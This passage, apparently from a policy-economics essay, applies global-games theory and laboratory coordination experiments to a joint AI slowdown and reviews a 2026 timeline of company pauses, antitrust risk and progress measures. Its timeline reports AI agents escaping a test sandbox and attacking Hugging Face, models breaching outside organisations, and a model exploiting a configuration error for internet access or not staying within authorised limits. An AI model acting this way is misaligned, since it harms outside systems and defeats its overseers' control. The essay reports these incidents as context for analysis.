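This is better evidence for multiple equilibria than the revival of attacks after new information. If an uninformative message changes behaviour only in the conditions where theory allows several outcomes, participants were probably choosing among those outcomes and not just making errors around a single one. The difference between conditions may not be as clear in every game, though. When people are very unsure about one another, they sometimes act on signals that have nothing to do with payoffs, even if they have to pay for the signals and don't expect others to see them.

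In the worked example, no second attempt can sustain itself in the second period, when readings have a precision of 4, so a speech that only asked developers to slow down should have no effect then. At a precision of 100, the same speech could determine whether there is a large attempt or none. Its failure at the lower precision would therefore be a poor reason to expect it to fail at the higher one.

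AI executives who call for a slowdown have seen their own companies' measurements, and they gain if rivals believe them and slow down. If other companies then slowed down, an observer couldn't tell whether the call had coordinated their expectations, revealed evidence about the danger, or both.

### Entering once or over ten rounds

Between attempts, Shurchkov's participants could learn more about the status quo. Duffy and Ochs (2012) removed this learning in *Equilibrium selection in static and dynamic entry games* to test whether extra time by itself changes coordination.

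In one experiment, 520 students in Pittsburgh played in groups of ten. In each game, a player either stays out and receives a fixed payoff of 20 or 50 points, or enters. Entering pays a value Y, between 10 and 90, if enough others also enter, and nothing if they don't. The higher Y is, the fewer entrants are needed. When Y is 45, for instance, six of the ten must enter. Everyone knows both Y and the number required.

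In the AI version, entering means slowing down, Y is the value of a successful slowdown, and the fixed payoff is what a developer gets by continuing. If the fixed payoff is 20 and Y is 45, a developer who slows down gets 25 more than by continuing if enough others join, and 20 less if they don't.

In the one-shot game, everyone entering and everyone staying out are both equilibria over a wide range of values. The global game prediction uses the same shortcut as before, assuming that each participant treats every possible number of other entrants as equally likely. At a value of 42, six participants must enter, so a participant needs at least five of the other nine to join. The chance of that is 50%, so entering is worth 21 points on average, just above the fixed payoff of 20. At 41, seven must enter, so the chance falls to 40% and entering is worth only 16.4. The predicted cutoff is therefore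 42.

The longer version lasts ten rounds. Participants can enter in any round, can't withdraw, and see after each round how many have entered so far. At a value of 45, if five have entered before the last round, anyone still outside can secure 45 points by becoming the sixth. A participant who would be the fifth in round nine can therefore count on a sixth in round ten. Repeating this reasoning back to the first round shows that it is safe to enter first. In this equilibrium, everyone enters at once whenever Y is above the fixed payoff, so the cutoff is 21 or 51.

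If waiting carries no penalty, many other equilibria exist too. Duffy and Ochs therefore ran another version in which an entrant loses half a point for each round of delay. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of that version, everyone enters immediately. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each participant would also choose well in situations that never arise. The table compares the predicted cutoffs with those estimated from participants' choices.

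| Game | Fixed payoff | Predicted cutoff | Average observed cutoff | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 20 | 42 | 30.2 | 22.6–37.8 |
| Ten rounds, free waiting | 20 | 21 | 28.5 | 22.8–36.2 |
| Ten rounds, costly waiting | 20 | 21 | 25.8 | 18.3–33.6 |
| One-shot | 50 | 62 | 52.0 | 49.7–54.5 |
| Ten rounds, free waiting | 50 | 51 | 50.4 | 48.9–51.6 |

With a fixed payoff of 20, participants coordinated more often than theory predicts in the one-shot game and less often than it predicts in the ten-round games. The shortfall contradicts the theory most directly when waiting is costly, because the game then has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Many participants apparently did not trust the chain of reasoning that makes going first safe.

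With a fixed payoff of 50, behaviour in the ten-round game matches the prediction almost exactly. But participants in the one-shot game used nearly the same cutoff with no later rounds to consider, so the match doesn't show that people reasoned backwards from the last round. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that people enter whenever they would all gain from doing so and the number of entrants required doesn't seem too high.

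The number of entrants required seems to matter a great deal. In the one-shot game with a fixed payoff of 20, a value of 25 requires nine entrants. A participant needs to be at least 80% sure that eight others will join for entering to be worthwhile, and most stayed out. With a fixed payoff of 50, a value of 55 requires only four entrants. A participant needs to be at least 91% sure that three others will join, but most entered. Duffy and Ochs likewise suggest that participants were bolder in the second game because fewer of them had to enter. By analogy, companies might accept worse odds for a slowdown that needs three of five developers than for one that needs all five.

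Duffy and Ochs found no significant difference between the one-shot and ten-round cutoffs at the same fixed payoff, and conclude that treating such games as one-shot "may not be unreasonable". But their test could easily miss a moderate difference. They ran only six sessions of each kind with a fixed payoff of 20, and cutoffs in sessions with identical rules differed by as much as 15 points, far more than the 4.4 points between the average cutoffs in the one-shot game and the game with costly waiting. Participants entered more often at nearly all values when waiting was costly, though not by enough to change whether average participation met the requirement.

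Their conclusion also can't cover the dynamic effects of learning. Everyone in their ten-round game knew Y from the beginning, so a slow start revealed only what other participants were doing. In Shurchkov's game, a failed attack also revealed that the status quo was strong, and participants' behaviour changed between stages.

### Do people use cutoffs?

Laboratory evidence supports threshold strategies more strongly than the exact cutoffs that theory predicts. In half of their one-shot games, Duffy and Ochs asked participants to name a cutoff before they learned the value. These cutoffs predicted about 87% of the same people's direct choices when the fixed payoff was 20, and about 93% when it was 50. Four in five participants never made a choice that was worse than the alternative regardless of what the others did.

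Participants did not settle on a common cutoff, however. With a fixed payoff of 20, the cutoffs they named averaged about 32 throughout, rather than the predicted 42. Their cutoffs became somewhat more alike with experience, with a standard deviation of about 14 points over all thirty games and 10 over the last five. Across all the experiments, participants still earned 96% of what they would have earned in the predicted equilibria, so high earnings are a poor test of whether people follow a particular equilibrium.

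As Duffy and Ochs recount, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had earlier compared the same kind of entry game with and without private signals. In both versions, most participants used cutoffs, and the average cutoff was below the global game prediction. It was somewhat lower when everyone knew the exact value, so full knowledge made coordination slightly easier.

As private signals become more precise, people in two-player laboratory games move towards the cutoff that is best for both, whereas theory predicts a move towards the risk-dominant cutoff. In the earlier example of two developers and a slowdown of value v, theory gives a cutoff of 0.5 when signals are very precise, although both developers gain from slowing together at any value above 0. If they behaved like these participants, better measurements would make them more willing to slow at values between 0 and 0.5, where theory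 predicts that neither would. This suggests that the theory may be too pessimistic about two well-informed developers, at least when neither gains by continuing while the other slows.

### When waiting signals cooperation

The option to wait helped much more clearly in an experiment by Brandenburger and colleagues, who designed the game so that waiting would reveal a player's intentions. Their theory starts with a two-player game, shown here with a safe payoff of 3.

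| A player's payoff | The other cooperates | The other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| It plays safe | 3 | 3 |

If both players must choose at the same time, a player should cooperate only if at least 75% sure that the other will too. When waiting is allowed, each player can lock in the safe choice immediately or wait without penalty. Those who wait learn whether the other player locked in, then choose between cooperating and playing safe.

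The argument that both will cooperate has three steps:

1. If the other player has locked in the safe choice, cooperating yields 0, so a player who waited plays safe too.
2. A player who intends to play safe whatever happens gets 3 either by locking in now or by waiting. Waiting might mislead the other player into cooperating and getting 0, so someone who prefers not to hurt others for no benefit locks in at once.
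3. A player who waits therefore intends to cooperate if the other also waits. Following that plan yields 4 if both wait and 3 if the other locks in, so it is never worse than locking in and may be better.

The second step needs only a very weak concern for others, because being considerate doesn't lower the player's own payoff. Brandenburger and colleagues found this concern in over 90% of participants in the sessions where they measured it. Participants who had it and believed that others did too were more likely to follow the cooperative plan.

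The experiment used groups of four, in which the best outcome required all four to cooperate. Some groups kept the same members, while others changed members at random. Groups rarely reached the best outcome without the option to wait, but both kinds of group reached it significantly more often when they had that option. The vast majority of participants chose to wait and then cooperate only if everyone else had waited. The improvement persisted when the researchers changed the wording of the message or told participants more about what the others had done.

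These results support the three-step argument more specifically than a rise in cooperation alone would. The three steps predicted which plan participants would choose, while equilibrium reasoning did not, because everyone waiting and then playing safe is a subgame perfect equilibrium even with considerate players.

The result is harder to apply if waiting has a cost. Let a be the payoff from joint cooperation, b the safe payoff, k the cost of waiting and q the chance that all the others wait. Waiting and then following the plan is worth qa + (1 − q)b − k, while locking in is worth b. Waiting therefore pays only if

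q ≥ k / (a − b)  (16)

With the payoffs in the table and a waiting cost of 0.2, q must be at least 20%. If four players decide independently, each of the other three must have at least a 58% chance of waiting. At a cost of 0.5, that minimum rises to 79%. Brandenburger and colleagues did not test this case, but it shows how a modest cost can bring back the doubt that is removed when waiting has no cost.

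AI companies could imitate the experiment only if each had a visible opportunity to bind itself to racing and declined it. For example, a company might refuse a long contract that required it to deliver ever stronger models on fixed dates. Its refusal would be evidence that it was not determined to race if a company that was determined would certainly have signed. But a company might also refuse because the price was poor or because it doubted it could meet the dates.

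### From student volunteers to AI companies

People in these experiments act on what they expect others to do, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI companies. Shurchkov found it with 15 players, and Brandenburger and colleagues found it with four, which is close to the number of companies at the AI frontier. The finding doesn't depend on any particular equilibrium. AI executives would have much stronger reasons than students to think about their rivals, but they could still be too optimistic or too doubtful about them.

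Participants' degree of optimism may not carry over to AI companies, because the stakes were tiny. In Duffy and Ochs' ten-round games, a participant who entered in vain gave up 20 or 50 cents, and a round of delay cost half a cent. A company that slowed alone could permanently lose customers and staff. Larger losses might make people more cautious or lead them to think harder about what others will do, so the experiments can't establish even whether companies would be bolder than the theory predicts.

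Participants in these entry games also played 30 or 60 times and saw the result each time, whereas AI companies may get only one or two attempts at a joint slowdown. Students who could expect another game within a minute had little reason to treat a failure as final. They were also anonymous and couldn't talk to one another, and Duffy and Ochs reshuffled the groups after every game so that nobody could build a reputation. Companies know who their rivals are and can negotiate, which should help them coordinate, but they also remember broken promises.

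The entry games did not become more dangerous while participants waited. Y stayed the same until the tenth round, which was a known deadline, and each round of delay lost a participant at most half a point. An AI slowdown might lose much of its value during a similar wait, and its participants wouldn't know when it would be too late to act. Staying out of the entry games also always earned the same number of points, so entrants didn't have to fear that others would profit at their expense. Cooperation was therefore probably higher in these games than it would be in an AI race where a developer gains a lot by continuing while its rivals slow.

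Most participants had equal power, unlike AI developers. Laboratory currency attacks succeeded more often when they included one large speculator, but giving that speculator more money or better information didn't significantly increase their influence. A leading AI company might therefore help to start a slowdown without a much larger lead or better measurements than it has now. But the laboratory speculator could decide alone, while a chief executive who is ready to slow down may also have to persuade a board, investors and senior researchers, each with a different view of the evidence and of what rival companies will do.

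## What does the record of AI slowdown attempts from 2023 to 2026 show?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter urging every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory announced such a pause. In the regime change game, this means nobody acted against the race, so developers learned nothing from the race's survival about how many of them would have to slow down together to end it.

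The events of 2026 are more informative because companies did stop some of their work. These events still can't test the global-games models, because there is only one race, nobody observes its resistance, and the evidence, the politics and the losses companies would face from slowing down all changed at the same time. But we can ask whether each step changed companies' private beliefs, their knowledge of one another, or those losses.

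### The sequence in 2026

The last column of the table is an interpretation, and some steps had more than one effect.

| Date | Step | Who acted | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate | One company | Shared beliefs |
| July | Employees call for tools to pace AI development | Staff of several companies, jointly | Shared beliefs |
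| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training after incidents | Two companies, separately | Private beliefs and the cost of continuing |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for pacing and rivals agree | Four companies, one after another | Shared beliefs |
| By 14 September | President Trump rejects guardrails on AI | US government | Higher cost of slowing |
| About 20 September | Consumers sue four companies over an alleged slowdown pact | Private plaintiffs | Higher cost of slowing jointly |
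| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | One company | Private beliefs |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | One company | Private beliefs |
| 29 September | Companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Six companies, jointly | Little |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | One company | Shared beliefs, once disclosed |
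| 30 November | Anthropic and OpenAI each call for limits on AI progress | Two companies, on the same day | Shared beliefs |

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivals learned that Anthropic was unlikely to slow down if it was behind, but they got no new evidence about acceleration.

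By June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. This protected it from slowing alone but gave any one rival a veto. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic would never have to keep such a promise, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a senior executive of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary.

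After July, it was common knowledge among the companies that senior people at each of them were worried about automated AI research. But the signatories also stated that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and one OpenAI employee added that nobody was willing to. None of the signatories promised to slow anything. A reader at a rival company could reasonably have concluded either that the others would join a slowdown or that none would start one.

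The August pauses had more immediate causes. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment of a security test, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight, a law firm, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its model during a structured evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

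Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in August it reported pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. The two companies may have been slowing down in the same weeks, but each was repairing its own safeguards, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. In the model's terms, the incidents lowered the responsible company's payoff from continuing but did not make its rivals more willing to slow down with it.

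### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as the four biggest laboratories setting aside years of feuds.

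None of them can have learned much about acceleration in nine hours, but they did learn what their rivals would support publicly. Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had not joined the industry's own earlier calls for a slowdown. But he had signed the 2023 letter and founded an AI company the same year, so that signature was a poor guide to what he would do.

Amodei's essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Next, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, possibly including limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, the United States would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

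Only the first step led to commitments that day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. One company went first and a rival followed within hours, which is the pattern a slowdown would need, but admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. Evaluators would help a joint slowdown if they let rivals confirm one another's pauses, although Fudenberg and Koh's results on detection suggest that such confirmation can also make companies less willing to stop on a common date.

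David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for rules that would favour them. As his challenge suggests, the endorsements are weak evidence that the companies wanted a joint slowdown, because a company that wanted only its rivals to slow would also have endorsed the essay.

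President Trump's response made a slowdown look harder. By 14 September, Axios had reported him saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Because the statement was public, every company knew that its rivals could not count on government support either. In the regime change game, that could raise the cost of joining and the number of companies needed, because nobody would compel the rest to follow.

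On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers monitoring of models, an internal verification team, an external auditor and a board committee. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* finds no deadlines, named auditors or penalties in the accord's 308 words, and argues that every signatory already had such controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more favourable and presents the accord as support for steps similar to embedded evaluation. The companies acted jointly, but none agreed to develop AI more slowly.

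A day earlier, Reuters had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on evidence that its rivals couldn't see. Giving up the release is better evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than a signature on the accord, but OpenAI was deciding what to do about one unsafe model, not inviting its rivals to slow down with it.

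### What companies may lawfully agree

Companies that agree to slow AI development together risk breaking American competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output among competitors. If the court decided that limiting output was the agreement's only purpose, the agreement would be illegal, and its safety benefits would probably not change that. If the limit were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh the limit's benefits for competition against its harm to competition.

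Four consumers brought such a case within about a week of Amodei's essay, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged harm is to paying subscribers.

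The lawsuit shows that plaintiffs can use public signals as evidence of an agreement. Executives who want to reassure their rivals that they would join a slowdown therefore have a legal reason to be vague.

Suppose that joining a slowdown carries an expected legal cost of 0.1, whether or not the slowdown holds. In the one-shot game with c = 0.4, a developer needs a 50% chance of success to join, instead of 40%, and the critical resistance falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A company that independently decides to stop training makes no agreement, so it avoids most of this cost. The cost therefore falls most heavily on the arrangements that would make slowing less risky, such as a common starting date or pledges that take effect when enough companies have signed.

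*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspects that large companies want regulation and an exemption to keep out smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under the protection of a waiver.

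Officials have been more open to cooperation on safety itself. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats and a Department of Justice process for reviewing planned collaborations in advance. That statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to address safety.

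So the companies could probably share a lot of technical evidence about danger but not agree on a date to stop. The law better explains why they paused separately than why they paused so rarely, since any company could have slowed alone.

### Two pauses that did not overlap

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company suspended both internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Anthropic may not have known about the pause, which OpenAI had announced by 25 September.

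OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so publicly until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had stopped training in response to OpenAI's pause could have stayed stopped for those three weeks, believing that OpenAI had not resumed. Fudenberg and Koh's model of slow detection leaves out this problem because developers in the model never restart.

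Anthropic's pause came after OpenAI's had ended. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay was meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei denies that any incident prompted the delay.

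UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) also reports more concrete changes. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, however, and make up for part of the delay.

Outsiders cannot check the dates because, as Tech Trenches points out, they never saw Anthropic's original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage as usual. Another replies that faking such a public pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. That risk may deter an outright lie, but not a favorable description of a delay that would have happened anyway.

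Anthropic had disclosed the delay a month earlier. Its 26 October filing for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business. This made the delay public but not common knowledge, because a rival might have missed a sentence in a long prospectus or doubted that others had noticed it. After the November essay, every frontier company knew about the delay and could assume that the others did too.

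Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 6% of its length. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits, so researchers make up much of the lost time later.

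As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimates that if companies followed this rule throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Its effect is larger because the wait applies to each new model. A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement.

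Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic lost less ground than that comparison suggests, and the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a slowdown long enough to matter.

### How much acceleration could companies see?

The best-known public measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

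Anthropic separately measured how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August, but the company published both figures only in September. The table separates public information from what companies knew privately.

| Period | Public evidence | Evidence private at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | METR's doubling time of 89 days | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI research |
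| April to August | METR's lower bound of 16 hours; Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May | Claude's share of leading research rises to 26% |
| September | Anthropic's research figures; OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" | Internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, until the press reported them |
| October to November | OpenAI's record of its models' perplexity | Staff doubts about releasing the strongest internal models, until the press reported them |

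Employees of other companies who signed the July statement therefore had no access to Anthropic's steepest curve. The public measure had also reached its limit two months earlier. Amodei's September essay came five days before Anthropic published its figures, so his rivals endorsed the essay without seeing them.

None of these directly measures how much faster AI progress has become. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and it has also reported finding no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. The ratings are compatible with that finding. If Claude led 26% of research by working time and did that part instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require removing half of all working time.

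OpenAI also based its 6 September claim on its own measurements. The company defined a research intern as a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026).

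In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure how much AI accelerates research, but they show why research need not speed up in proportion to the share of work that is automated.

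In late November, OpenAI began publishing perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a possible basis for shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Rivals no longer have to guess this information. But if the result from the one-shot game carries over, better public information can make several outcomes possible again. Companies also can't learn much from a capability score about how many rivals would join a slowdown.

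OpenAI complains of this second kind of ignorance, writing that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It also writes that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its complaint is direct testimony that companies are unsure about one another, although OpenAI also has reason to emphasise this uncertainty because it wants binding rules for its rivals.

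### Did failed attempts discourage later ones?

In the model of repeated attempts, a failure makes the next attempt harder for a time because developers learn that the race isn't among the easiest to stop. The record contains hardly any failures of this kind. The 2023 letter and the September endorsements involved no joint slowdown, and OpenAI's September pause was to repair its security. Nobody has yet tried to get several companies to stop together and found that too few joined.

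If one nevertheless counts OpenAI's pause as an attempt, what followed doesn't look like discouragement, because Anthropic disclosed its own delay within four weeks after OpenAI resumed. But different companies made the two decisions, and Anthropic probably had new evidence by then. Discouragement would show up in a company's expectations about its rivals, and no one has published those.

The change in what companies ask for is more suggestive. In September, Amodei proposed that companies and governments coordinate, and in November he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance. OpenAI now wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Companies might take these positions because they had lost faith in voluntary coordination, but also because they had just faced a lawsuit and a sceptical regulator, or saw an opportunity as power shifted in Washington.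 Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this political change was close.

Incidents explain the timing of the August and September pauses better than any theory of coordination. OpenAI stopped work soon after discovering its own failures and resumed once it had made repairs. By Amodei's account, incidents do not explain Anthropic's delay in November. Pauses caused by incidents could still matter for coordination, since a dangerous event can persuade several companies at once. But rivals whose systems had not failed showed little sign of joining.

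Competition explains the February policy change and why the pauses were short. It may also explain why Anthropic was willing to wait in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because American labs had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic slowed down when it faced less competition, as one would expect from its February policy.

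The commercial explanation also has some support. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models ten days before its listing on 19 November, and that customers couldn't see the training run it delayed. But the company held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, which fits the commercial explanation less well. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Critics such as Sacks add that large laboratories can afford safety rules that would burden smaller competitors.

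Commercial interest explains other decisions less well. OpenAI gave up a planned release and postponed its own stock market listing, though it may have feared the liability or the loss of trust if another system escaped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, but that at other times circumstances may have left it little choice in ways that outsiders can't see.

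These explanations predict different things about the next pause.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Discouragement after failure | After a joint attempt fails, companies with similar evidence and costs expect fewer rivals to join the next one |
| Incidents | Companies pause after their own serious failures and rarely at other times, whatever their rivals do |
| Competition | Pauses grow longer with a company's lead and end when a rival catches up |
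| Law | Joint pauses follow soon after legal protection, without new evidence of danger |
| Commercial motives | Companies stop work that is far from the market and pause more often around share offerings or votes on regulation |

To make these comparisons, researchers would need training schedules that companies gave to an outside party before any pause, and executives' regular private forecasts of what their rivals would do. Evaluators embedded in the companies could collect both.

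Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that no new law had followed as of early December 2026. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Competition and commercial motives would both look less important if it extended the delay while a rival launched a stronger model, and more important if it began training as soon as a rival moved ahead, with the security work unfinished. Starting on time after completing that work would fit almost every explanation.

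## Can the timing of disclosures and deadlines bring a slowdown forward?

An evaluator that cannot order a slowdown may still influence when developers learn something and when they have to decide whether to slow down. Economists have designed such schedules mainly for central banks and bank supervisors, who usually want to stop people from acting together, as they do in a bank run. A joint slowdown requires developers to act together, so a schedule that prevents a bank run could also prevent a slowdown.

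### A promise to publish only if developers lose faith

Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) ask in *Informational Puts* how a designer should release public information when players could settle on a good or a bad equilibrium. The title refers to put options, which insure investors against a fall in prices. The designer's information similarly insures players against others losing confidence.

In AI terms, many developers each choose to slow or race, and each can change its choice only at random moments, such as when its plans come up for review. Slowing becomes more attractive as more of the others slow. All developers share the same estimate of the danger, and a public evaluator is their only source of new evidence. Some possible level of danger must also be high enough that a developer would slow even if nobody else did.

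The evaluator sets a target for participation, equal to the share of developers that would have slowed if each one decided to slow whenever it reviewed its plans. If developers review their plans once a quarter on average, the target is 63% after one quarter and 86% after two. The evaluator publishes nothing while participation stays close to the target. If participation falls too far short, the evaluator releases a signal that will probably make developers slightly more worried but has a small chance of making them much less worried.

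Suppose each developer slows down whatever the others do once the probability of serious danger reaches 70%, and races whatever the others do when it is below 20%. The probability is now 68%. If developers drift back to racing, the evaluator releases a signal that raises the probability to 70% in 92% of cases and lowers it to 44% in the other 8%. An honest signal can't change the average probability, so a likely small rise has to be balanced by an unlikely large fall.

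When the probability rises to 70%, every developer that reviews its plans at that point slows down. A developer that reviews its plans earlier can foresee this. Because it will be stuck with its choice for a while and wants to match the other developers, it slows down immediately, and the evaluator never has to release the signal.

At 66%, a signal that raises the probability only to 68% is enough, because developers already know that everyone slows at 68%. The same reasoning applies at 64%, 62% and so on, down to 20%. Without this chain, the promise would often be too weak. For example, no honest signal can raise the probability from 40% to 70% in more than 57% of cases.

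The bad result in the example, 44%, is halfway between 68% and the lower limit of 20%. Even after publishing a bad result, the evaluator can keep developers slowing with further promises, so it has no reason to break its promise when it is time to publish. Koh and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind brings participation arbitrarily close to the highest level possible in any equilibrium, whichever equilibrium the players settle on.

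Below the lower limit, slowing wouldn't be worthwhile even if everyone joined, so promises aren't enough and the evaluator has to publish precise evidence at once. If the probability of danger is 10%, the best signal raises it to just above 20% in about half of cases and otherwise lowers it to zero. Delay makes this harder because developers keep switching to racing, and those that remain then need stronger evidence to slow.

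This result still holds after the change of aim because the theorem covers whichever action the designer prefers. Koh and colleagues also extend it to games in which players can't reverse their actions. But AI developers fit its assumptions poorly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing developers, stopping alone is always worse than racing if the rival will never stop, however great the danger, so the chain of reasoning would have no starting point.

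The evaluator also wouldn't be the only source of evidence, since companies have their own measurements. And there are only a few companies. Koh and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for a finite number of players, but halving their bound on the remaining shortfall takes 512 times as many players. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for four or five companies.

### Why an early warning can't start a slowdown

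In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) study a supervisor who wants to stop depositors from running on a sound bank. The supervisor promises to announce, on a date in the near future, whether the bank's failure has become inevitable. The announcement takes into account the bank's finances and any withdrawals by then.

Waiting for the announcement costs a depositor a little if the bank fails. A depositor who plans to withdraw regardless of the announcement should therefore withdraw now, so anyone who waits must plan to follow it. If nobody who waited withdraws after a reassuring announcement, the bank survives. Waiting is then safe, and every depositor waits if the announcement is soon enough.

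Basak and Zhou's supervisor needs two conditions. A short delay must cost little, and each depositor must see some chance that the bank will fail whatever the others do and some chance that it will survive whatever they do. In their two-player example, withdrawing at once is worth 1, staying with a bank that survives is worth 2, and staying with one that fails is worth 0. If p is the chance that the bank survives regardless and d is the cost of withdrawing late, a player who waits expects at least 2p + (1 − p)(1 − d). This is more than 1 when

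d < p / (1 − p)  (17)

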